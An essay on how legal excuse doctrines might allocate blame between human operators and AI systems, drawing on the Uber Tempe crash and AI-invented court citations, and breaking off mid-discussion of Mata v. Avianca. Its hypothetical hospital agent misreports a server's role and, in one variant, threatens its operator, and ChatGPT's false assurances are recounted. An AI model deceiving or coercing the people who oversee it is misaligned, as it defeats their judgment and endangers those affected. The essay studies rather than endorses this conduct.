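# Legal excuse doctrines as a guide to allocating blame between humans and AI

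## Justification, excuse and denial of responsibility

Excuse doctrines are the rules of criminal law for people who did something wrong but do not deserve the usual blame for it. In a standard case, a robber threatens to kill a woman unless she drives the getaway car. She has helped with a robbery, but a court may still acquit her. Judges and legislators have developed these rules over centuries, mostly in cases about a single accused person and sometimes another human who had threatened, deceived or goaded the accused.

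The same problem now comes up between people and AI systems. Many systems carry out long tasks by themselves and stop only to ask a person to approve a risky step. The person may have seconds to decide and may know only what the system reports about the step. If the step does damage, people will ask how much blame the person who approved it deserves. Excuse doctrine is an obvious place to look for an answer, though nobody designed it for cases in which a machine creates the pressure or supplies the false information.

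A joint failure is a harm to which both an AI system's output or action and a human decision contributed. It usually involves several parties. The operator is the person who supervises the AI system or approves its actions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the operator's task, time and permissions. The developer is the organisation that built the system.

### Offence and defence

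A person commits a crime by committing an offence without a defence. An offence is made up of elements, some concerning what happened (the *actus reus*) and others the accused's state of mind (the *mens rea*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives the example of theft, which in English law requires that someone who takes another's property act dishonestly and intend the owner to lose it permanently. The usual mental elements are intention and recklessness, which means knowingly running an unjustified risk. Some offences require only negligence, where the accused failed to notice something that would have stopped a reasonable person.

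The prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, but a court can convict without ruling out a defence, such as having acted under threats, if nobody has produced evidence of it. Some theorists think offences and defences differ only in this procedure. Others think the procedure differs because an offence describes an act that people have a general reason not to do, while a defence explains why a particular person should escape conviction for it. English law treats consent in both ways. Under the sexual offences statute of 2003, the prosecution must prove that consent was absent. Under the assault statute of 1861, consent is a defence, and a court may convict if nobody raises it.

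### Three kinds of answer

*Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law* separates three kinds of defence using three replies a man might give when he admits hitting someone and is asked why. He might say that the other man was trying to strangle him, that the other man had needled him all afternoon and he finally lost his temper, or that a new medicine had affected him so strangely that he had no idea what he was doing.

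Self-defence against the strangler is a justification, a claim that an act that is normally an offence was right or permitted in the circumstances. Lost temper is an excuse, because the man concedes that he should not have hit anyone but denies that he deserves blame, or full blame, for it. Blaming the medicine is a denial of responsibility, a claim that he lacked the capacities needed for anyone to judge him at all. Criminal courts also treat consent and the prevention of crime as justifications. The legal excuse closest to lost temper is provocation. The other leading excuse is duress, which applies when someone offends because another person threatens death or serious injury. Defendants who deny responsibility mostly plead insanity or infancy.

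Real cases do not always fit neatly into justification, excuse or denial of responsibility. Suppose a fire engine runs a red light on the way to a fire and causes a serious crash. The driver might claim a justification, that he did the right thing in an emergency, or only an excuse, that what he did was understandable under pressure. Which description is better may depend on how fast he was going. A person who kills an abusive partner may plead all three: that the killing was necessary self-defence, that the abuser provoked it, and that years of abuse had brought on a mental illness.

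The distinction between justification, excuse and denial of responsibility matters even though each plea can lead to acquittal. It has some legal effect, because a person may be entitled to fight off an attacker who has only an excuse, but not one whose attack is justified. It also guides courts in developing a defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that judges who treat necessity as a choice of the lesser evil will extend it to different cases from judges who treat it as giving way under enormous pressure. The distinction also matters to the accused. Gardner argues in *The Gist of Excuses* that a self-respecting person wants to give an intelligible account of what she did and have others judge it by proper standards. Saying "I was not responsible" gives that up. An operator might hope to avoid blame by saying either "anyone in my seat would have approved it" or "I was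 in no state to judge anything", but only the first defends the operator's judgment.

Not everyone accepts three classes. *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin 2013) treats insanity as an excuse with an unusually wide reach. It notes that excusing conditions vary in how many kinds of action they affect, how long they last, and whether the obstacle is in the person or the surroundings. Childhood is lasting, general and internal, while failing to see someone in poor light is brief, narrow and external. Many conditions fall in between, such as a short spell of confusion from dehydration, and an operator's exhaustion at the end of a night shift seems to be another. Exhaustion is internal and affects almost everything she does, but it passes with sleep and often has an external cause. The three classes are still useful for distinguishing the claims people make in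 their defence, but the exhaustion example suggests that the line between excuse and denial of responsibility is not sharp. Lawyers also dispute where justification ends, especially when someone acts on a reasonable mistake.

### Why excuses excuse

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that excuses mark the cases where punishment is useless. A threat of prison cannot influence someone who does not know what he is doing or cannot control it, so punishing him inflicts pain without any benefit. As Stewart (1999) explains in *Legality and Morality in H.L.A. Hart's Theory of Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that even if the threat could not have deterred this offender, punishing him might deter others who would otherwise commit crimes and hope to fake insanity or accident. If deterrence were all that mattered, the law might therefore do better without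 excuses.

Hart based his own explanation of excuses on the idea that criminal law is a "choosing system", which gives people reasons to obey and then leaves the decision to them. Excuses protect such a system because they let people predict when the law will interfere with their lives and spare them punishment for what they could not have helped. Hart was willing to accept some loss of crime control in return. He applied the same reasoning to negligence. In his view, the accused must have been capable of taking the precaution that a reasonable person would have taken, because otherwise the court is punishing without fault.

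Brink and Nelkin build a general theory of responsibility on Hart's formula that a person must have had normal capacities and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". In their theory, responsibility consists of normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to recognise that an act is wrong and the ability to act on that recognition. Insanity may destroy either ability. A competent person can lack situational control through no fault of her own, as when a gunman leaves her with only terrible options. Both parts rest on the idea that blame is fair only for those who had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. A person needs to have had the capacities, whether or not she used them, so someone who could have been attentive but did not bother has no excuse.

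The theory allows for degrees, and its two parts may interact. Adolescents resist peer pressure less well than adults do, so the same pressure may excuse a teenager but not a forty-year-old. Brink and Nelkin also reject the argument that a person who could have resisted with a gun to his head could have resisted without one, which would make almost any failure of control inexcusable. Someone with a paralysing fear of public places might leave home only to escape death, but that does not show she could have gone out for groceries. The same reasoning applies to tired people, since somebody can nearly always say that they would have paid attention if their lives had depended on it.

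Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version of the fair opportunity theory fails to account for ignorance of wrongdoing. A person with ordinary capacities in an ordinary situation might still not know that an act is wrong, and this ignorance seems to affect how much blame they deserve. The objection is serious for a complete theory of responsibility, but it matters less for operators because they are usually ignorant of a fact about the system, not of a moral truth.

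Gardner explains excuses by standards of character. A person has an excuse if, in doing wrong, she still showed as much courage, care or self-restraint as others had a right to expect of someone in her position. He distinguishes this from the popular idea that an excuse shows an act to have been "out of character", since a cowardly act is cowardly even if it is the person's first. He also denies that each person's own capacities set the standard. His example, loosely modelled on the Northern Irish case *R v Clegg*, is a young and inexperienced soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. When a motorist reaches for her documents, he thinks she is reaching for a gun and shoots her dead in panic. He may well have been incapable of staying calmer, but Gardner thinks this does not excuse him, because coping with tension is a soldier's job and a soldier who cannot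 do it is unfit for the role. The standard may be lower for a recruit than for a sergeant, but only because their roles differ.

Hart and Gardner would treat an operator who has neither the training nor the aptitude to judge an AI system's requests differently. For Hart, her inability to meet the standard is a reason not to punish her, while for Gardner it shows that she is unfit for the work and so counts against her. Gardner has good reason to resist a rule that gives the least careful people the most generous excuses. But his test depends on a role with settled standards, and approving an AI system's actions is a new role whose standards are often whatever the deployer has written down. He allows that law can settle a role's standards where they are unclear. He also notes that some roles, such as that of a victim of domestic violence, ought not to exist and cannot supply standards for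 judging anyone. A job that requires more careful decisions an hour than any person can make is arguably another such role, and judging the worker by its demands would leave out the organisation that designed it.

Neither theory does much to explain the most common excuses, such as tiredness, stress and looming deadlines. Sliwa's "Good Intention Account", set out in *The Power of Excuses*, covers these as well as duress and ignorance. When someone does wrong, others may normally infer that she lacked a morally adequate intention at that moment. An excuse blocks this inference by tracing the wrong to something else, such as misleading evidence, too little time, a stumble or a collapse of self-control. Suppose Jones stirs poison into Smith's tea, with every reason to think it is sugar. He has an excuse because he intended to sweeten the tea. If he took the packet from a bathroom cupboard without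 reading the label, he has no excuse, because he lacked the intention to check.

In another of Sliwa's cases, an overworked emergency doctor on a night shift has to decide quickly how to treat a stroke patient, and gives slightly too much weight to survival over quality of life. Her choice is wrong, but she is trying in a sensible way to do the best for the patient, and the strain of the night suggests that she is neither negligent nor reckless. She has more in her favour than a doctor who chooses the same treatment to raise the bill.

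According to Sliwa, tiredness and stress excuse a person when they make her lose self-control, so that she still has a good intention but it no longer guides what she does. Self-control usually wears away gradually. The excuse fails if this happened because she drank too much or picked a fight, but it can hold if the cause was a sleepless baby or an unmanageable workload. This account fits a colleague who loses her temper better than a tired operator who approves a bad request, because the operator's failure is one of attention. The account can cover her only under the limits of attention and time, which Sliwa lists alongside the limits of the will. The issue is then whether she still meant to check properly, and a record of her clicks will rarely be enough to establish that.

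Sliwa's account also fits poorly with the legal defence of duress. On this account, a parent who calmly steals a wallet because someone has threatened her child has no excuse, though the theft may well be justified. Yet a defendant who pleads duress relies on having thought rationally about the threat, weighing it and giving in as others might have done. Sliwa limits the account to moral practice and leaves extending it to law for later work.

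### When a moral excuse is not a legal one

Duff explains in *Excuses, Moral and Legal* why moral and legal excuses differ even when they lead to the same result. Suppose I knock over your vase and break it because I did not know, and could not have been expected to know, that it was there. Morally, I must answer for breaking it, and my ignorance is my excuse. In a criminal court I have nothing to answer for and need no excuse, because criminal damage requires intention or recklessness, and my innocent mistake means that I never committed the offence.

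Responsibility, which Duff understands as having to answer for something, differs from liability to blame or punishment. Someone who offers an excuse accepts responsibility but tries to block liability. Outside the law, people must answer for harm they cause even without fault, but in criminal law the prosecution generally has to prove fault before the accused must answer at all. Exceptions include English food safety and drugs offences, where the prosecution proves certain facts and the accused then has to show due diligence or lack of knowledge. Depending on the offence charged, an operator's claim that "the system misled me" may therefore be a moral excuse, a denial that any offence took place, or a defence that the operator must support with evidence.

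Some moral excuses have no legal counterpart. There is no general defence of being tired or in a hurry, and courts keep the list of defences short. At sentencing, however, they can treat almost anything that bears on blame as mitigation, a reason for a lighter punishment. Between a full defence and mitigation lie partial excuses, which lower the grade of the offence or the blame without removing it. In English law, provocation long reduced murder to manslaughter, until Parliament replaced it with a defence of loss of control. *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law* contains the objection that "partial" is the wrong word, because such a plea is a complete defence to murder and no defence to manslaughter. Everyday blame comes in degrees, whereas a court either convicts someone of a given crime or does not.

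Criminal guilt is only one of the things at stake after an accident. A conviction publicly condemns the offender and allows punishment, which is why the standard of proof is so high. Tort law, the civil law of injuries, mainly makes the wrongdoer repair the victim's loss. Goldberg (2015) writes in *Inexcusable Wrongs* that tort law has "little patience for excuses", which he explains by its purpose of letting victims hold wrongdoers answerable to them. In Harvard Law School's *John Goldberg on inexcusable wrongs, torts and private law*, he gives the example of a driver who is determined to be careful and usually succeeds, but who may still be liable for one mistake that injures someone.

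Moral blame differs from both criminal and civil liability. It can be slight or severe, it needs no court, and a person with an excuse may still owe something to whoever was harmed. If a housemate's favourite mug slips from my soapy hands, I may deserve no resentment, but I still owe her an apology and perhaps a new mug, which I would not owe if somebody else had broken it. Sliwa takes this as evidence that excuses change how a person is responsible without ending the responsibility. An operator could therefore be innocent of any crime, make her employer liable for damages, and still owe the injured person an explanation.

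### The hospital server

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer network by itself, to look after its servers at night. The agent needs a person's approval before it switches anything off. Shortly after three in the morning, it reports a suspected fault and asks the night operator to approve taking a server offline, and the operator approves. The server was carrying readings from the bedside monitors on one ward. The nurses' screens freeze, several minutes pass before anyone notices that a patient's oxygen has dropped, and the patient suffers lasting injury.

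The hospital is the deployer, and the company that built the agent is the developer. The agent's request and the operator's approval both contributed to the injury, so this is a joint failure. Assume that the fault was minor and the server should have stayed on, so nobody can justify the approval. The operator meant no harm, so a prosecutor would have to look for recklessness or negligence. Four variants change the circumstances of the approval.

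- (A) The request comes with a 60-second deadline. Everything in it is accurate, and the operator is rested. Can shortage of time excuse the approval by itself, and does it matter who set the deadline and what would have happened if the operator had let it run out?

- (B) There is no deadline, but the agent states that no live patient data will be affected. This is false. Was the operator entitled to rely on the statement, or did the job include checking it? If the belief was reasonable, is there any offence left to excuse?

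- (C) The agent adds a threat against the operator in case of refusal. The example leaves open whether the threat concerns the operator's life, job or reputation. Which threats, if any, are grave enough to excuse an approval that endangers patients, and does it matter that a machine made them?

- (D) The request is accurate and unhurried, but it is the 300th of the shift. The operator is exhausted, looks at the screen, takes in nothing and approves. Is this a lack of capacity, or ordinary tiredness of the kind that courts consider only at sentencing? The operator might also have been at fault earlier, for carrying on when she could have asked for relief. Lawyers call this prior fault: blame for having brought about the very condition on which a defence now relies. And if the hospital planned a shift with 300 approvals in it, how much of that fault is the hospital's?

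## Time pressure: the Uber crash in Tempe

In variant A of the hospital example, the operator is rested, has accurate information and has 60 seconds to decide. Rafaela Vasquez had far less time when a self-driving test car under her supervision killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber had built the driving system and was testing it on public roads, so it was both developer and deployer. Vasquez was the operator, and her job was to watch the road from the driver's seat and take over in an emergency.

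The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. But its report is still the most detailed record of what the car, Vasquez and Uber each did.

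### The last six seconds

Shortly before ten at night, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road at a place with no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 miles an hour.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
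| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches the label several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to "bicycle" and predicts a path outside the car's lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes the label to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes the label to "bicycle", directly ahead, detects an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
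| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system changed her label, it also discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would keep walking into the car's lane.

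Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking at more than about 0.7 g, roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over. Uber said it had added the delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. An operator who relied on the alert therefore had a fifth of a second to act.

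Investigators estimated that an operator who was watching the road would have had longer, two to four seconds, to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached her.

### The drive and the months before it

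Before leaving Uber's garage, Vasquez put her own phone at the bottom of the centre console. According to a video service's records, her account streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash at 9:58. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards that part of the console. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on the next lap. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on her company phone. If so, Uber's working practices might be partly to blame for the distraction, but on either account she was not watching the road.

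The NTSB found no evidence that the operator was tired, and ruled out drugs and lack of training as factors. She had finished a three-week training course that included practice with motorised dummies that behaved like jaywalking pedestrians, and had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

Several of Uber's decisions had made the car more dependent on its operator. The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

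In the autumn of 2017 Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Until then one operator watched the road while another logged events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to the driver, saying that a new tablet made logging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissing nine and retraining the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez.

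The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

### Who faced charges

In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, as Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

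Prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020 with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR reported in *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Under her plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

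In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death by grossly failing to notice a serious risk. Endangerment means consciously disregarding a risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone is hurt. The plea therefore shifted the accusation from Herzberg's death to the danger Vasquez created by not watching the road. Plea bargains reflect what each side will accept, so this one doesn't necessarily reflect a theory of blame. Because of the plea, no court ruled on whether lack of time, trust in the system or Uber's decisions gave her any excuse.

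### Blaming the device

One possible defence was that the car, not Vasquez, was driving. American courts had rejected a version of this argument decades earlier, in cases about cruise control. In *State v. Packin* (1969), police caught a New Jersey motorist doing 69 miles an hour in a 50 zone. He said he had set his newly repaired cruise control to 50 and the car "took off" while he was not looking at the speedometer. The appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it. It noted that he only had to touch the brake to regain control.

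The defendant in *State v. Baker* (1977) had a stronger excuse. He offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the accelerate position, and that he had pressed the off button, pressed the coast button and tapped the brakes without immediate success. The Kansas Court of Appeals still upheld his conviction and a ten-dollar fine. He had relied partly on a Minnesota case in which a court cleared a driver who went through a flashing red light after his brakes failed without warning. The Kansas court distinguished brakes and throttles, which a car needs, from a device to which the driver has "voluntarily delegated partial control".

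These cases show that a person who hands a task to a machine remains responsible for it, but they give little guidance on how much blame the person deserves. Neither state required proof of fault for speeding, and the Kansas court accepted that a stuck cruise control might count in mitigation. Negligent homicide, however, does require fault. The reasoning in *Baker* also fits an employee less well than a private motorist, because Baker chose to use his cruise control, while Uber chose the system in Vasquez's car and paid her to let it drive. But she could take over at any moment by braking or steering, much as Packin could. The United Kingdom has instead given users of authorised self-driving cars immunity from many driving offences.

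### Sudden emergencies

The sudden emergency doctrine in tort law covers people who must act without time to think. A court compares what they did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same emergency, even if a calmer person with more time would have chosen better. The best-known example is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a New York case from 1941. An armed robber running from his victim got into a taxi and threatened to shoot the driver. The driver braked hard and jumped out while the taxi was still moving. It mounted the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The judge dismissed their negligence claim because someone in sudden mortal danger need not show the judgment of a person who is safe.

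If the taxi driver acted reasonably in the circumstances, he was not negligent and had nothing to excuse. The emergency doctrine is therefore not really an excuse, which is how it can exist in tort law, where few excuses are available. Some American states have stopped giving juries a separate instruction on emergencies because the ordinary test of reasonable care already covers them.

The doctrine does not excuse people for creating the emergency. A driver who speeds round a blind corner and finds a child in the road may steer as well as anyone could, but she is still liable for driving too fast. Courts are also less willing to apply it when the person should have expected the emergency.

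Both limits count against Vasquez. Nobody could fairly criticise her for failing to stop the car in the second or so she had after looking up, but she had so little time because she had been looking away. Uber had also trained her for events like a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The doctrine would excuse how she steered in the last second, but not her inattention during the previous five.

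### How far back to look

Judging Vasquez by the last second before the crash gives a different answer from judging her by the last six. Mark Kelman's *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law* (1981) treats this as a general problem, arguing that lawyers often settle a case before the legal argument starts, by choosing how long a period to examine. A narrow time frame covers only the moment of the offence, while a wider one includes the events and choices that led to it. Kelman thinks courts switch between the two without a principled reason and usually without noticing.

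Two Kentucky cases cited in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) illustrate the point. In 1879, a man who had killed someone on being woken claimed that a sleep disorder made him violent. The court thought that, if this was true, he had been reckless to fall asleep in a hotel's public room while carrying a deadly weapon, but it knew of no law under which it could punish him for that. In 1954, a driver who had killed a pedestrian said that he had blacked out. The court refused him the defence because he had driven despite knowing that he often blacked out at the wheel. It cited the earlier case without explaining why the two should be decided differently.

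A court that looked only at the last second before the Tempe crash would find Vasquez blameless, but one that started a few seconds earlier would find that she was looking at the console while a visible pedestrian crossed in front of her.

She looks more blameworthy when the whole shift is considered. She had placed the phone in the console before the car left the garage, the programme was already playing, and she glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On this view, the crash resulted from how she had decided to do her job, not from one unlucky glance.

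Uber's share of the blame is much larger when we consider the months before the crash. It cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, turned off the Volvo's built-in automatic braking without fully replacing it, and rarely checked the footage from its cameras. By the month before the crash, it also knew that at least 18 operators had broken its rules on phone use.

The wider view also takes in Vasquez's training and the phone ban, which instructors went over with operators in their first week, so it does not simply move the blame from her to Uber. A court that considers several periods can find fault in each, and with more than one party. Kelman's criticism applies more directly to the decision about whom to charge. With Vasquez as the only defendant, a trial would have focused on what she did that evening, and Uber's choices would have mattered only so far as they helped or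 hurt her case.

Robinson offers a way to deal with earlier fault without misdescribing the last moment. Some statutes deny a defence to anyone who helped create the need for it, even innocently. In his example, a defective muffler on a camper's vehicle starts a forest fire. The camper burns a strip of land to stop the fire spreading and, under such a statute, has no defence to a charge of arson. Robinson thinks this is unfair and harmful, since the law should encourage people to make firebreaks, whoever started the fire.

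Robinson would allow the defence for the later act and punish the earlier one, according to what the person intended or foresaw when committing it. Someone who starts a forest fire to have a reason to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak keeps his justification for the firebreak, which may save a town. But he is liable for starting the fire and for the damage to the farm, which he planned from the beginning. The example closest to a car crash is a speeding driver who must either hit two pedestrians or swerve into a grocery shop. Swerving is justified, but Robinson would still hold the driver liable for recklessly destroying property, because speeding created the danger.

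Courts, however, usually deny the defence to people who contrive the conditions for it, as Christopher explains in *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017). Most theorists would grant the defence and punish the person for contriving those conditions. Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical puzzle, because a person's innocence at one time has no bearing on their fault at an earlier time.

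This approach suits Vasquez's case well. She could do nothing useful in the final second, so her blame depends on what risk she knowingly took when she set off with the show playing. She knew the rule against phones, that people crossed in the wrong places and that her job was to catch the system's mistakes. Robinson's method would produce something close to a conviction for endangerment, but because of the plea bargain, we can't say that anyone reasoned that way.

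### Loss of vigilance and the moral crumple zone

Vasquez's behaviour can be seen more sympathetically, because people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and report the occasional double step. The volunteers missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. The NTSB reviewed later research on automation, including studies of air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, and found the same weakness. Supervisors are also worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, so improving the technology can make its supervisor less reliable.

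In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame even though she had little control over the failure. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Htin applies the idea to Tempe, describing Vasquez as a "liability sponge" and her streaming as a symptom of lost vigilance. On this view, a person with nothing to do looks for something to occupy her mind.

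The timing makes part of this explanation hard to accept. The show began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so mental fatigue from that evening's drive cannot be why Vasquez started it. Complacency built up over months is more plausible, since she had ridden the same route 73 times and must have learned that the system usually coped. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

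But this explanation may not excuse her. On Brink and Nelkin's theory, her blame depends on whether she had a fair opportunity to do better. Although nobody can stay fully alert for hours by willpower, almost anyone can avoid turning on a television show. An operator who watched the road with her hands near the wheel and still reacted too late would be a much better example of a moral crumple zone.

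The research on vigilance weakens Uber's position more than it strengthens Vasquez's. If operators predictably lose attention, a company that relies on one operator as its main protection against a fatal error should expect that protection to fail. Uber also had precautions available, since after the crash it went back to two operators and installed cameras that sounded a chime whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. Holding Uber responsible for not doing this earlier would not require clearing Vasquez. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, a jury divided fault between a driver and a manufacturer.

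### The 60-second deadline

The hospital operator in variant A is alert and has done nothing like playing a television show. She lacks only time. Whether that helps excuse her depends on what would have happened when the minute ran out.

If the request would have expired and left the server on, the deadline did not create an emergency. Letting it pass was safe, and a careful operator who could not check what the server did would have let it pass. Approving anyway looks negligent unless the hospital had taught her that expired requests were failures on her part. If the agent would have gone ahead without her, she could still have refused, which takes no longer than approving. Her position is strongest if she reasonably believed that delay would cause something worse, such as the loss of the whole network. A court should then treat her much like a driver who swerves to avoid a child, and ask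 whether approving was a reasonable response to the danger as she understood it, even though the fault turned out to be minor.

The hospital operator has sixty seconds, compared with two to four in Tempe, but she needs more time because she has to find out what a server is for, whereas Vasquez only had to see a pedestrian and brake. If a screen beside the operator lists the wards that each server supports, a minute is plenty and she should have looked. If she has to call a ward and wait ten minutes for the answer, she could not have made an informed decision within the limit, and her approval was a guess that the hospital had asked her to make.

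The operator's excuse also depends on who set the 60-second limit. If she had shortened the timer herself to clear her queue faster, she, like the speeding driver, could not rely on the resulting rush as an excuse. If the hospital set it, she did not create the emergency and keeps whatever protection the doctrine gives her.

The hospital is harder to fit into Robinson's scheme, which deals with people who cause the conditions of their own defence. The hospital created the conditions for someone else's defence, one based on haste. Even so, Robinson's reasons for examining earlier conduct apply just as well when the earlier and later acts belong to different parties. The hospital's earlier act was setting the deadline, so one can ask what it knew at the time. If its managers had seen records showing that operators never checked a request in under a minute, and kept the limit anyway, they knowingly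 took a risk with patients. If nobody had considered the risk, the hospital was at most negligent.

A criminal court would still have trouble convicting the hospital. Setting a short deadline is not usually an offence in itself, and Robinson concedes that the earlier conduct is not always a crime. The relevant knowledge may also be spread among several people, since the manager who picked 60 seconds may not have known that the server carried patient readings, and the engineer who did know may never have heard of the deadline. A defence lawyer would also argue that the operator's own decision to approve came between the hospital's choice and the injury.

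A civil court has fewer of these problems. It can hold the hospital liable for its employee's negligence and for its own in designing the task. Htin proposes judging such designs by the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*). Suppose one hurried approval in 10,000 causes an injury costing $2 million, and a longer deadline would prevent it. The expected loss is $200 per request, so the hospital is negligent if it could have given operators enough time to check for less than that. For a minor fault that could wait until morning, a longer deadline would cost close to nothing.

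## Deception: lawyers who filed cases invented by AI

In variant B of the hospital example, the operator has time to think, but the agent has given her false information about the server. Courts have ruled on many people in a similar position, because lawyers keep filing arguments that cite cases invented by AI. Citing a case tells the judge that an earlier court has already decided the point, so an invented case can lead to a wrong decision. The usual penalties are fines, costs orders and professional discipline, but judges assess blame much as criminal law does, by what people knew and what they should have found out.

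The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such rulings from around the world. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put its total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier the total was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, and Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. The database can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

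### What Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT

The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, which the US District Court for the Southern District of New York issued in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of "super search engine".

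Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it produced an argument without any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and it generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. He never had the full text of any of them. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not checked any of the cases.

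On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca passed their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing. In April, Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to produce copies of the cases, which Schwartz took to mean that the court could not find them either. The lawyers sent excerpts, one of which, *Varghese*, started as a claim over a man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had looked for the full *Varghese* decision without finding it, though his testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before the first filing. On 25 May, after the judge had threatened sanctions, the lawyers first admitted that ChatGPT was the source.

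Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he presented these answers as proof that ChatGPT had assured him the cases were reliable. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake. He said the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was responding "without regard for the truth".

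The date matters because an assurance can explain a mistake only if the person received it before making the mistake and believed it. In Schwartz's second account, he neither received the assurance beforehand nor believed it.

### Why the court found bad faith

Carelessness alone would not have justified the sanctions. When one side asks for sanctions under the federal rules, the other has 21 days to withdraw the challenged document, and the court may penalize a statement just for being unreasonable. Judge Castel acted on his own initiative, without that 21-day period, so he had to find subjective bad faith.

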